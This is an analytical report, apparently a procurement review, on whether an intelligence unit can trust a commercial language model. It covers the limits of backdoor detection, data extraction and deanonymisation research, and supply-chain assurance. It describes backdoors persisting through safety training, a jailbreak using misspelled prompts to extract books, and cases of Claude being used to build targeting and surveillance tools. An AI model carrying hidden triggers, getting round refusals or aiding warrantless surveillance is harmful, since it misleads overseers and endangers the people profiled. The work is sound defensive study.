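A detector that does well on one set of models can fail on another. In one TrojAI round, four teams' detectors separated poisoned from clean language models perfectly. On 12 further models whose backdoors worked less reliably, the worst of the four did about as well as guessing. Detectors can also mistake clean models for poisoned ones, because clean models sometimes learn accidental shortcuts that look like planted triggers. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security challenge and list models above 7 billion parameters among the subjects TrojAI left open. They recommend combining tests with checks on where the model came from.

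Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of network, someone who sets the weights directly can hide a backdoor that no practical test could detect. However, Khilar notes that these proofs do not cover an attacker who can only supply training data.

Further training does not reliably remove hidden behaviour either. Researchers at Anthropic found that a range of safety training methods left deliberately planted backdoors in place. Methods designed to remove backdoors have done better, but Reese and colleagues say that a defender still can't be certain the model is free of them afterwards.

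### What 30,000 clean tests would prove

Khlaaf and West give safety integrity levels (SILs) as an example of risk thresholds. Each level sets a range for the probability that a safety function, such as a valve closing when the pressure gets too high, fails when needed. At SIL 4, the strictest level, the function may fail at most once in 10,000 demands.

Suppose the intelligence unit wants to show that its model wrongly leaves out fewer than one important message in 10,000. If the model fails each test with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record, a statistician sets that chance to 5 per cent:

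(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

The unit needs about 30,000 tests without a single failure to bring the 95 per cent upper bound on the model's failure rate below 0.01 per cent.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand, from Khlaaf and West | Tests without failure needed to reach the level |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 3,000 |
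| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 30,000 |

The unit intercepts 4,000 messages a day, so it could collect the 30,000 it needs in just over a week. Checking them at a minute and a half each would take 750 hours, or about three weeks' full-time work for all six linguists. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47,000 tests. The tests also have to be independent, so forty messages from one conversation would count for much less than forty from different callers.

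The unit would learn a good deal about ordinary mistakes from all this work, but very little about a backdoor. The bound applies only to messages like those in the test. If no test message contains the adversary's phrase, the failure rate for messages that do contain it could be anything up to 100 per cent.

Suppose the phrase appears by chance in one ordinary message in a million. The probability that none of 30,000 test messages contains it is then 97 per cent. A backdoor that worked every time the phrase appeared would add only 0.0001 per cent to the average failure rate, far too little to push a model above the SIL 4 limit. But the adversary decides which messages contain the phrase, and could put it in every important one on the day of an attack.

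A very large test could still catch a backdoor that sometimes works without its trigger. The highest rate Hu and colleagues measured on prompts without the trigger was 0.06 per cent. At that rate, 30,000 tests would produce about 18 of the attacker's commands, but on their standard set of command tasks the rate was 0.0 per cent. A stray malicious command is also easy to recognise, whereas a linguist would probably take a missing message for an ordinary mistake.

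The same calculation applies to the detectors. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but its actual false-alarm rate could still be about 20 per cent. Khilar's method was tested on six clean models, so its rate could be almost 40 per cent.

### The intelligence unit's model

The unit has neither the weights nor the training data, so it can only send prompts and study the answers. That rules out most of the methods in the table, including the most successful ones. The reviewer could ask the developer, or a government laboratory with access to the weights, to run a scanner. Microsoft's scanner missed 5 of 41 poisoned models. If that rate held for the unit's model, a clean scan should cut the reviewer's suspicion of a backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase to about an eighth of what it was. But nobody has shown that the rate holds for a model this large, and the scanner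 is best at detecting certain fixed outputs, which do not include leaving out a message. Matsuoka concludes that the scanner cannot certify a large frontier model.

The unit could run several thousand of the most capable adversary's messages from its own archive of intercepts through the model and have linguists read the ones missing from the summaries. If the adversary has already used the phrase, this test would include it without anyone having to guess it. The test would miss an adversary who was saving the phrase for a crisis.

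Researchers have repeatedly detected planted behaviour in small models, so *Mind the Gap* overstates the problem when it calls such behaviour undetectable. But its claim that no available test reliably finds planted behaviour holds for a model of this size, especially when the buyer can't inspect the weights. The reviewer can therefore use testing to estimate how often the model makes ordinary mistakes, but not to rule out a backdoor or replace the missing record of the training data.

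## Judging what personal data in a model exposes

A model can reveal information about people even if nobody has tampered with it. Khlaaf and colleagues' argument about exposure makes four claims that need different evidence, though they treat them as a single danger. First, outsiders may be able to extract personal data from a commercial model. Second, an adversary may use the model to find, profile or target people. Third, the armed forces' own prompts and fine-tuning data may leak. Fourth, a government may be able to conduct surveillance without the warrant it would otherwise need.

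Only some of the personal data a model can expose comes from its training data. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, in which a model stores and reproduces particular training text, from inference, in which it derives sensitive information from the text it is given. A model has memorised the harbour worker's telephone number if it reproduces the number from its weights, and it makes an inference if it identifies the right port from the worker's anonymous posts about tides and ferries. A model with a search tool can also look the number up. Deleting the harbour website from the training data would prevent only the memorisation.

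### What a model memorises

A model has memorised a training text if training has made it give that text an unusually high probability. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce memorised text by prompting it. The probability that a model continues a prompt with a particular text is the product of its probabilities for each token:

P(text | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

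Suppose each digit of a ten-digit telephone number is one token. If the model gives each correct digit a probability of 0.9, it will print the whole number in about 35 of 100 attempts, and will almost certainly print it at least once in ten. If the model picks digits at random, the chance is one in ten billion per attempt.

Longer and less random text is harder to judge, because a capable model can complete many phrases it has never seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares training text with similar text from outside the training data. The researchers gave OLMo 2, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, the openings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next 10 tokens exactly. It did so for 7.54 per cent of the passages in its training data and 1.84 per cent of those outside it, so about a quarter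 of the apparent extractions were probably good predictions rather than memorization.

The same study shows that memorised text can be impossible to extract. For books in the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, a 50-token passage could count as memorised even if the model's probability of producing it was around 10⁻²¹. Nobody could send enough prompts to see such a passage even once. Cooper and colleagues therefore call text extractable only if there is sound evidence that the model memorised it and a realistic number of prompts will almost certainly produce it. A reviewer should use the same standard, since a telephone number in the weights does not expose its owner if nobody can extract it.

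### Extraction from commercial models

*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) recounts early work that recovered hundreds of training passages word for word from language models, including some that were rare and sensitive. Later studies found that memorisation increases with model size and with how often text is repeated in the training data. Among similar languages, models also tend to memorise more of those with less text available, which could matter for a language that only six of the unit's analysts can read. Some estimates cited in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) put the share of training sequences that models memorise between 0.1 and 10 per cent.

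Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) report the most striking results on commercial products in *Extracting books from production language models*. In August and September 2025 they gave four models the opening words of a book, asked for an exact continuation, and kept asking for more. When a model refused, they sent randomly misspelled versions of the instruction until one worked. The table shows their best single runs on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

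| Model | Misspelled instructions tried | Share of the book recovered almost word for word |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

These figures show that the safeguards on commercial models don't reliably prevent extraction, but they are weak evidence of how much personal data could be extracted. The web contains many copies of *Harry Potter* and quotations from it. Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven books still in copyright, and most of their experiments recovered 10 per cent or less. The models tested are also older than the ones on GenAI.mil.

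Makhlouf and colleagues tried to extract personal data from GPT-J-6B, an older open model whose training data included emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Using 5,000 prompts that imitated blank email headers, they recovered 374 real addresses. The model also produced invented addresses, but they could identify the real ones because they had the original emails. An adversary without those emails would have to check each address elsewhere.

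An outsider can therefore extract some personal data from a commercial model, most easily details that appear on many pages. A search engine will often find the same details faster. The main exception is information that someone has since taken down. If the harbour worker deleted the telephone number last year, a model trained earlier may be one of the few places that still has it.

### Testing whether a record was in the training data

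Khlaaf and colleagues also cite membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The attacker already has the record and usually measures the probability the model assigns to its text, preferably comparing the result with that of a similar model that was not trained on the record.

*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) found that one of the strongest attacks worked on models of up to a billion parameters, but in practical settings its AUROC stayed below 0.7, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

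Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran a cleaner experiment. They repeated the last stage of pretraining for a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, adding one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, chosen by coin toss. They compared the result with a twin model that the Allen Institute had trained on the same data in the same order, without those documents. Even with this twin, which no real attacker would have, their planned test detected only 3.8 per cent of the documents that the model had seen once, with false alarms on 1 per cent of the documents left out. At those rates, an attacker who tested 10,000 records, of which 100 were in the training data, would correctly flag about 4 and wrongly flag 99.

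The test improved to 31.4 per cent when the researchers refined the score and set a separate threshold for each type of document. It also detected most documents that the model had been trained on between four and eight times. Groups of documents were far easier to detect than single ones. The AUROC was 0.990 for groups of 20 documents, and it was almost as high when the researchers replaced the twin with a model trained on the same data in a different order.

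This attack is a minor threat to a person whose web page was used in training. Knowing that the harbour page was in a corpus of trillions of words reveals little about the harbour worker. The threat would be much more serious if the unit fine-tuned a model on its intercepts, because the adversary wrote those messages and has copies of them. If it could query the fine-tuned model, it could test twenty messages from one radio network and perhaps learn that the unit had been listening to that network. The attack would be difficult because it requires the model's token probabilities and a similar model for comparison, but a state might manage it.

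### Identifying people without memorising them

A model can help someone find a soldier without having memorised anything about that soldier. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, collected the posts of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers had a model summarise each user's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 people, named the wrong person for 25, and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

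The researchers acknowledge that these users were probably easier to identify than most, because people who link to their real names may not care much about anonymity. They also tested the agent on interviews with 33 scientists, from which Anthropic had removed some identifying details before publication. The agent apparently identified nine of the scientists, though the researchers had to judge the matches by hand.

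An intelligence unit would also have many callers with no online profile. Suppose that only 100 of 1,000 callers have one, and that the agent names the wrong person for 7.4 per cent of all callers, as it did in the Hacker News test. It would name about 67 people correctly and 74 wrongly, so more than half of its names would be wrong. In the test, where everyone had a profile, 90 per cent of its names were right.

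Locating people works in much the same way. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports a test on 1,697 Twitter users from 2010. Models with a restricted search tool had to find each user's home from a week of posts. The best model's median error was 20.1 kilometres, compared with 727 kilometres for always guessing New York City. For 135 users, at least one of the six models guessed within a kilometre of home. Most of those users had mentioned a student hall, a street or a similar place, while the homes of 17 were identifiable from clues such as slang, local sports teams and transit lines. Anthropic thinks most of the other 23 were lucky guesses.

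Because the posts had been public for years, the company also checked whether the models had memorised them. It gave the models only the pseudonyms of 185 users and asked where they lived. No model did better than always guessing New York. A model might still recognise a post's wording without recognising its author's pseudonym, but the result suggests that the models were mostly reasoning from the posts.

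Photographs gave even stronger results. Without tools, the best model located 6,000 photographs with a median error of 37 kilometres and placed 23.7 per cent of them within one kilometre. Top players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess where a street scene is, had a median error of 151 kilometres on a similar but not identical task. Photographs from after the models' training gave similar results, so the models can't have relied mainly on memorised pictures. They drew on what they had learned in training about pubs, road signs and coastlines, and no privacy filter would remove that.

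In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf and colleagues cite a report about someone who added face recognition to Meta's smart glasses. A commercial face-recognition service found web pages about a stranger, and a language model inferred the stranger's name and job from them. The information came from the face search and the web pages, but the paper presents the case as a danger of personal data in foundation models.

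### Iran and the US Navy

Bresnick and Probasco write that Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models "to find and target U.S. bases", and cite Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The report supports a narrower claim. It describes an Iran-linked user who used Claude to develop targeting recommendations against US naval forces in the region. The account mentions ships, aircraft and personnel, but no bases, and it doesn't describe an attack that used the recommendations.

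With Claude's help, the user built software to compile targeting handbooks. The handbooks contained a list of US personnel taken from the captions of public military photographs, identifiers that ships and aircraft broadcast, scripts for querying commercial satellite images, and a list of websites that revealed naval movements. The user also had Claude collect known security flaws in the kinds of satellite and communications equipment found on ships. Anthropic banned the account and informed the authorities.

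This is good evidence that an adversary can use a commercial model for targeting, although it comes from the company that sells the model and outsiders can't check it. It does little to show that personal data in the weights is dangerous, because the names came from captions the user collected from the web. The same software would still have found them if Anthropic had removed every sailor's name from Claude's training data.

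In the report's other surveillance cases, the user also supplied or collected the personal data, and the model did work that would otherwise have needed programmers, translators or analysts. Another Iran-linked user built a system that profiled hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora, starting from an existing list. A user linked to the Chinese government gave Claude messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups to find Uyghurs in Syria who might be open to recruitment because they were short of money or separated from their families.

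The Pentagon could not have prevented any of this by buying or refusing to buy a commercial model. The company that runs a model can prevent some of it by refusing requests and closing accounts, but those safeguards don't work on models that an adversary runs on its own computers. In the test with Twitter users, Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, had a median error of 26.4 kilometres, not much larger than the best closed model's.

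### Leaks of the armed forces' own material

Military prompts can leak without any model memorising them. The developer may store them, or staff may send them through an intermediary who isn't authorised to see them. Anthropic's threat report describes a criminal group that sold cheap access to Claude, secretly passed customers' traffic to a different model and stole their login details. An officer who used such a service to edit a briefing would have disclosed it to the group running the service.

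Fine-tuning is riskier in a different way, because it puts the material into the weights. Developers often train on a fine-tuning dataset several times, and repetition makes text easier to extract and to detect. The unit could measure the danger before giving anyone access to the model. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) describes a suitable test. Researchers fine-tuned two small models on a set of emails, including 2,000 that contained telephone numbers. They then prompted the models with the text before each number and counted how often the models produced the exact digits. The unit could run the same test with invented numbers inserted throughout its own data, so that a successful extraction would reveal no real information.

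A third way to use secret files is to keep them in a database that the model searches when it answers. This keeps the files out of the weights, but outsiders who can query the system may still learn what the database contains. Makhlouf and colleagues studied an attack in which someone splits a document in two, asks about one half, and checks how closely the answer resembles the other half. A close match suggests the document is in the database. An adversary could try this with its own messages and would not need the model's token probabilities.

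Armed forces also expose their people in ways that don't involve AI models. *Tracking The Trackers* (Master, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examined the 1,000 internet addresses that users of the US Army's unclassified networks in the continental United States requested most often over two months in 2024. It found that 21.2 per cent belonged to trackers, which collect information about people who visit websites, and that one address belonged to TikTok. The information trackers collect can end up with data brokers. An adversary looking for soldiers would probably learn more from it than from trying to extract names from a chatbot.

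### Surveillance without a warrant

The US government can buy information that it would need a warrant to demand. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* explains how this came about. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a telephone company hand over seven days of a customer's location history. In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Court extended this reasoning to shorter periods. Agencies maintain that these rulings apply when they compel a company to hand over records, but not when they buy similar records from a data broker.

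The Pentagon acknowledges that it buys such data but has not said how much. Press reports suggest it buys a great deal. US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, and several branches of the military reportedly bought access to a database that gains over 100 billion records of internet traffic a day. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to stop agencies from buying certain sensitive data without a warrant, but the Senate didn't take it up.

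The government considered all this legal before language models existed, but a model makes the data more useful. Older software mostly linked records that shared a name or phone number, and analysts had to sort the information into categories first. A language model can read unsorted posts and transcripts, so an analyst can start with a description, such as people likely to join a protest, and ask who fits it. The Pentagon says existing law already forbids mass surveillance of Americans, a claim central to its contract dispute with Anthropic, but its interpretation of the law doesn't count purchased data as surveillance.

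Communications that agencies intercept abroad raise a related problem. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the National Security Agency had nearly 350,000 foreign targets in 2025 and also collected the messages of Americans who were in contact with them. Executive Order 12333 permits bulk collection overseas without naming a target. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* argues that language models weaken three rules meant to protect Americans in this material:

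- Agencies must usually delete unreviewed messages after five years, but may keep those with intelligence value. A model could write justifications for keeping far more messages than people ever could.
- Reports replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1". A model might work out the name from the rest of the report without anyone making the required request.
- Under Section 702, searching for an American by name or email address leaves a record. A model could answer a question about who is organising a march without anyone entering a name.

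These are arguments about what could happen. The evidence that models can recover masked names comes from studies like the one by Lermen and colleagues, which used public posts and published interviews. A short intelligence report may contain fewer clues. However, a case in Anthropic's threat report shows how easily someone can remove a legal check from a surveillance system. A consultant apparently working for Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. One part of the platform wrote an intelligence file on any telephone number, and at the consultant's request, it stopped requiring a court order.

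The surveillance claim therefore holds, but mainly because of the data a government gives the model. If purchased or intercepted data becomes training data, as Khlaaf and colleagues fear, an agency also can't simply delete a five-year-old message from the model's weights, as it could from a database.

### Removing data, unlearning and differential privacy

Developers can try to remove personal data before training, which works best for details that a model can't infer from other data. If no copy of the harbour worker's number gets into the corpus, the model can only guess it. But filters miss numbers written in unusual ways, and developers can't remove all names without making the model worse at reading news, history or intercepted messages.

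A case involving cyberattack material suggests that removing training data does little to reduce a general ability. The Chinese company Moonshot removed such material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still far above the previous model's 33 per cent. The model presumably learned much of this ability from ordinary text about programming and networks. Finding people likewise relies on knowledge of places, languages and habits that appears all over the web. Removing personal data is therefore a reasonable way to protect a telephone number, but it would do little to stop a model from locating the number's owner.

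Unlearning means removing the influence of chosen data from a trained model. The most dependable method is to divide the training data into parts, train a separate model on each, and retrain only the model whose part contained the unwanted record. Developers of large commercial models generally train one model on all the data, so they would have to retrain it from the start. Methods that need less computation adjust the finished weights until the model stops producing the unwanted text, but this may only hide the information. In 2024, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that models retained an average of 21 per cent of the knowledge that unlearning was supposed to remove. The figure rose to 83 per cent when the researchers rounded the weights to four bits, a common way to save memory.

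Khlaaf and colleagues cite a reconstruction attack as evidence against unlearning. The attack compares the model from before and after a deletion, so the attacker needs access to both versions. But the evidence from methods that require less computation is consistent with their broader claim that no available method reliably removes personal data from such models.

Differential privacy offers an actual guarantee. It limits how much any single record can change the result of training. Let M be a randomised training method, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible trained models,

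Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε gives more protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails. To enforce the limit, developers cap how much each training example can influence the weights and add random noise to every adjustment.

Suppose δ is zero, ε is 1, and an attacker thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a certain record was in the training data. However the attacker examines the model, they can become at most e/(1 + e), or about 73 per cent, sure that it was. With ε = 8 the limit is 99.97 per cent, which is hardly any protection. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, no membership inference attack on a model with ε = 1 could detect more than 2.7 per cent of the training records on average, compared with the 31.4 per cent that Banaei and colleagues detected without this protection.

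Training with differential privacy makes a model less capable. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with differential privacy at ε ≤ 2. Google detected no memorisation in its tests, but said that the model performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The guarantee also applied to each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than to each person. If a telephone number appears in ten sequences, the limit on their combined influence corresponds to ε = 20, which gives no practical protection. Differential privacy also doesn't prevent inference, since a model can still learn from thousands of people which slang belongs to which city.

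### What remains on a classified network

Running the model on the intelligence unit's secret network reduces some exposures and has no effect on others.

| Exposure | What isolation prevents | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction of personal data | Outsiders can't query the unit's copy | Anyone can query the public version, and staff can query the unit's copy |
| Targeting by an adversary | Nothing | The adversary can use public models or run its own |
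| Leaks of the unit's material | Prompts don't reach the developer, and outsiders can't test for intercepts | Staff without permission to see a file may get its contents from the model, and someone may copy the weights |
| Surveillance without a warrant | The model can't search the live web | The model can analyse intercepts and any purchased data on the network |

It is easy to overlook that a model can leak data to colleagues. Secret networks normally limit each file to people who need it for their work. If the unit fine-tunes one model on all its intercepts, everyone who can use that model may be able to extract text from files they aren't allowed to open. Keeping the intercepts in a searchable database instead avoids this if the software checks each user's permissions before passing a file to the model.

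Isolating a model also does little to limit what it can infer. Anthropic's models identified where photographs were taken without using a search tool, and the Malian platform used only models hosted on the agency's own premises. A secret network may even make improper surveillance harder to discover, because fewer people can see what analysts ask.

### The finding for the intelligence unit

Personal data in the model's weights is not a good reason to refuse the unit a model for translating and summarising intercepts, because the public version already exposes the same data. But the reviewer should forbid fine-tuning on intercepts unless the unit keeps the resulting weights as secret as the most sensitive intercept used, and limits access accordingly.

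When the model proposes people for surveillance, however, something it has memorised about a namesake could affect which names the analyst sees. The unit can test for this without access to the weights. It could take 200 old files, replace each caller's name with an invented name from the same region, and run both versions several times. If the proposals change, something other than the messages is influencing them. If none of the 200 changes, the unit can be 95 per cent confident that the problem affects less than about 1.5 per cent of similar files.

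Even a model that passed this test could wrongly infer that an anonymous caller was a particular person, and the analyst might approve a telephone tap on that basis. The reviewer should therefore let the model propose someone only if it cites the supporting intercepts and an analyst confirms the person's identity from other evidence. To add purchased location data, the unit should need the same legal authority it would need to demand that data from a telephone company. Neither condition depends on knowing where the model's training data came from, and both would be just as necessary for a model that the state had trained itself.

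## What supply-chain records, tests of origin and contracts can prove

Testing can't rule out a backdoor in the intelligence unit's model, so the reviewer needs evidence about the people who made the model and the files they used. Most of the methods software buyers already use to collect such evidence also work for AI models, but engineers designed them mainly to catch unauthorized changes. No such change occurs when a crawler copies a false page exactly as an adversary wrote it.

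### Vetting the supplier

A military buyer usually vets the company first. In the United States, a contractor that handles secrets needs a facility clearance, and investigators look at its ownership, its senior managers and how it protects classified material. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that Anthropic received a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Claude also passed the government's security checks for cloud services, at the highest levels for unclassified work.

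Vetting can show that no hostile government owns the company and that staff with access to secrets passed background checks. It doesn't cover people outside the company who might do harm, such as those who comment on the harbour worker's website, and investigators may never hear of a rater whom a subcontractor hired abroad. The result can also go out of date quickly. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, having identified no such risk before then.

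### Bills of materials and tests of descent

A buyer can ask for an AI bill of materials. SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for listing the parts of a software product, now have fields for models and datasets. An SPDX entry for a dataset can record who supplied it, how they collected it and whether it contains sensitive personal information.

A useful list for the unit's model would name the data brokers, the firms that hired the raters and every AI model that generated training examples. OpenAI's public summary for GPT-6 Astra omits some of these names, so a reviewer could learn something new from even a short confidential list. But the reviewer would have to trust that the supplier is truthful and knows what went in. "Common Crawl, 2013 to 2026" would be an accurate entry even if the crawl contained 500,000 poisoned documents.

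A buyer who has a model's weights can independently check one kind of entry, the model it was built from. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Zhu and colleagues compared the weights of 21 open models and correctly identified the related pairs. Such a test could expose a contractor who sold a fine-tuned Chinese model as its own work. It would not show that a model had been trained on another model's answers, as OLMo 3 was on Qwen's, because such training does not copy weights.

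### Hashes and snapshots of the data

A snapshot is a stored copy of a dataset as it was on a particular day. A developer that keeps a snapshot and a hash of each file can show years later which version of the harbour page it used.

A developer can also seal an entire corpus with a single code without showing the corpus to anyone. Software hashes every document, joins the codes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one code, the root, remains:

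parent code = H(left code ‖ right code)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two codes end to end. The developer gives the root to the buyer before delivery. To prove later that a page was in the corpus, the developer hands over the page and the neighbouring code at each step up to the root. With 10 billion documents there are 34 steps, since 2³⁴ is the first power of two above 10 billion. At 32 bytes each, the codes take up about a kilobyte.

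In an investigation like the one into the 300 lapsed domains, the developer could prove which suspect pages it had used, and it could not swap in a cleaner corpus without changing the root. Proving that a page was absent is harder because it requires a corpus sorted by hash, someone who has checked the sorting, and the exact text of the page. Filters alter the text of most pages, so the developer would have to seal the raw copies as well.

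All this assumes that the data was sound when the developer hashed it. If an adversary poisoned a page before the crawler copied it, the page still gets a valid hash.

### Signed models

To sign a model, the developer combines a hash of the model's files with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the files came from the holder of the secret key and that nobody has changed them since. This protects the model on its way to a secret network and while it is stored there.

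In 2023, the company Mithril Security demonstrated an attack in which it altered an open model to give a false answer about the first person on the Moon. It uploaded the model under the name of the real developer, EleutherAI, with one letter missing. If EleutherAI had signed its models, a buyer could have checked the signature and spotted the fake at once.

But a signature cannot show that the training text was benign, or even that the signer was honest. Jia Tan signed the XZ Utils releases that contained the backdoor, and the signatures were valid. If poisoned pages had taught the unit's model to leave out messages with the heron phrase, the developer would sign that model in good faith, and the unit's signature check would pass because the file had not changed since signing.

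### Attested training records

A sealed corpus and a signed model don't prove that the model was trained on that corpus. A developer could seal a clean corpus and train on a different one. Attested training is meant to provide evidence that a particular training run, on particular data, produced the delivered weights.

One method relies on processors that can sign a statement of which program they ran and which data went in, using a secret key from the manufacturer. The buyer has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the key.

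Another method is to repeat parts of the training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that a developer hand over its data, its code and copies of the weights saved during training. A verifier can then rerun selected stretches and check whether they lead from one saved copy to the next. The developer also has to commit in advance to the random numbers that set the order of the data, which would make the data-ordering attack mentioned by Khlaaf and colleagues much harder. In experiments, Choi and colleagues caught a wide range of cheating, but on models far smaller than today's commercial ones.

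The chance of catching a developer who faked part of the record depends on how much the verifier reruns. Suppose the run has 1,000 stretches, ten of them false, and the verifier picks 50 at random. The chance that at least one of the false ones is among them is about

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

for roughly 5 per cent of the original computation. That might deter a company with a reputation to lose, though it would have to let outsiders see its most valuable secrets.

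Even a perfect record would not remove the unit's main worry. In the attack through web pages, the developer trains on exactly the data it declared, in the declared order, so every segment of the training run passes verification.

### Independent audits

An auditor can examine the content of training data as well as its history, but many audits don't. The international certificate that Anthropic cited to DefenseScoop covers how a company manages AI, so it provides little evidence of whether any particular page in the data is true.

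Suppose auditors read 10,000 documents drawn at random from the pretraining data. Souly and colleagues got their largest model to produce gibberish when roughly two documents in a million were poisoned. At that rate, the sample has a 2 per cent chance of containing even one poisoned document. If one in a thousand is poisoned, the sample will contain about ten. The audit would be quite good at exposing a large, crude campaign but almost useless against a small one. The auditors would also have to recognise the poison, which might look like an ordinary technical note.

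The same effort is much more likely to reveal poisoning in the material that paid workers produce. Sanderson and colleagues planted their backdoor with about 90 poisoned examples, 2 per cent of the set that taught the model to refuse. An auditor who read 200 examples chosen at random from that set would have a 98 per cent chance of seeing at least one poisoned example, and an example that complies with a harmful request stands out in a set meant to teach refusal. At a minute each, one person could read the whole set of about 4,500 in two weeks. Commercial developers probably use far larger sets, but an auditor could start with the examples on subjects that matter to the buyer, such as military Arabic.

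### Contract terms

Contracts can oblige a supplier to keep its records and use them on the buyer's behalf. The unit could require the developer to store the training snapshot for as long as the model is in service, search it within a fixed time when an intelligence service names a suspect source, report any suspected poisoning, and name its subcontractors. It could also prohibit replacing the model with a new version that the unit has not tested.

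A contract proves only that the supplier made these promises. Its penalties encourage the supplier to be honest about what it knows, but a developer can't report a poisoned page it never noticed. Damages also don't help a person whose phone the unit tapped because of a corrupted summary.

### What official rules require

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual US defence authorisation act, requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires. The framework must cover "data poisoning risks", and the technology it protects includes "data used in the development of such system". The Pentagon must then change its procurement rules, or take similar action, to make contractors follow the framework.

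The requirement has several weaknesses. Congress set no deadline for the framework, only for a progress update after 180 days. The Pentagon must weigh the benefits of any rule against how much it would slow AI development. The duties apply to companies that have an agreement with the Pentagon to develop, store or run the technology. A firm that supplies raters to OpenAI has no such agreement, so the rules would apply to it only if OpenAI imposed them. The law also bases the level of security on the harm that theft or tampering would cause, which suits a dataset kept in secure storage better than one that strangers wrote in public.

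The neighbouring provision, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), required a department-wide policy on AI security by mid-June 2026 and a report to Congress by the end of August. The section lists model tampering and supply-chain attacks but does not mention data poisoning or training data. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* puts data poisoning under section 1512, but the statute has it in section 1513. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) suggests that both sections could help the Pentagon prepare for poisoned training data. That is a fair reading of section 1513, but the text of section 1512 gives it less support.

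Section 1532 of the act bans DeepSeek and other AI based on the supplier's nationality, so it would probably not exclude an American model that had learned from a Chinese one. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires a Pentagon team to assess the performance of major AI systems by 2028, more than a year after commercial models were used to help run a war.

Congress has not clearly required AI bills of materials. ReversingLabs, a software security company, quotes a passage from the legislation stating that Pentagon rules on software bills of materials "should also apply" to AI. But the passage is worded as an opinion, beginning "We believe", and neither section 1512 nor section 1513 mentions bills of materials.

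The following year's act may add a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which was among the House Armed Services Committee's subcommittee proposals. A U.S. Senate bill refers directly to poisoning and to compromised training supply chains. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate's armed services committee had each passed a version of the act, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Incident reports would spread warnings faster, but only after someone had discovered the poisoning.

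The most specific official advice on web data is voluntary. In *AI Data Security* (May 2025), the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand recommended tracking where data comes from, checking hashes and signing trusted revisions. They discussed the attacks by Carlini and colleagues on web datasets, and advised buyers of foundation models to consider demanding a certificate that the training data contained no known compromised material. A developer can honestly give such a certificate because it covers only known compromises, but this also limits its value. The same American agencies' earlier guide, *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (April 2024), is mainly about protecting a finished model, for instance by checking its signature.

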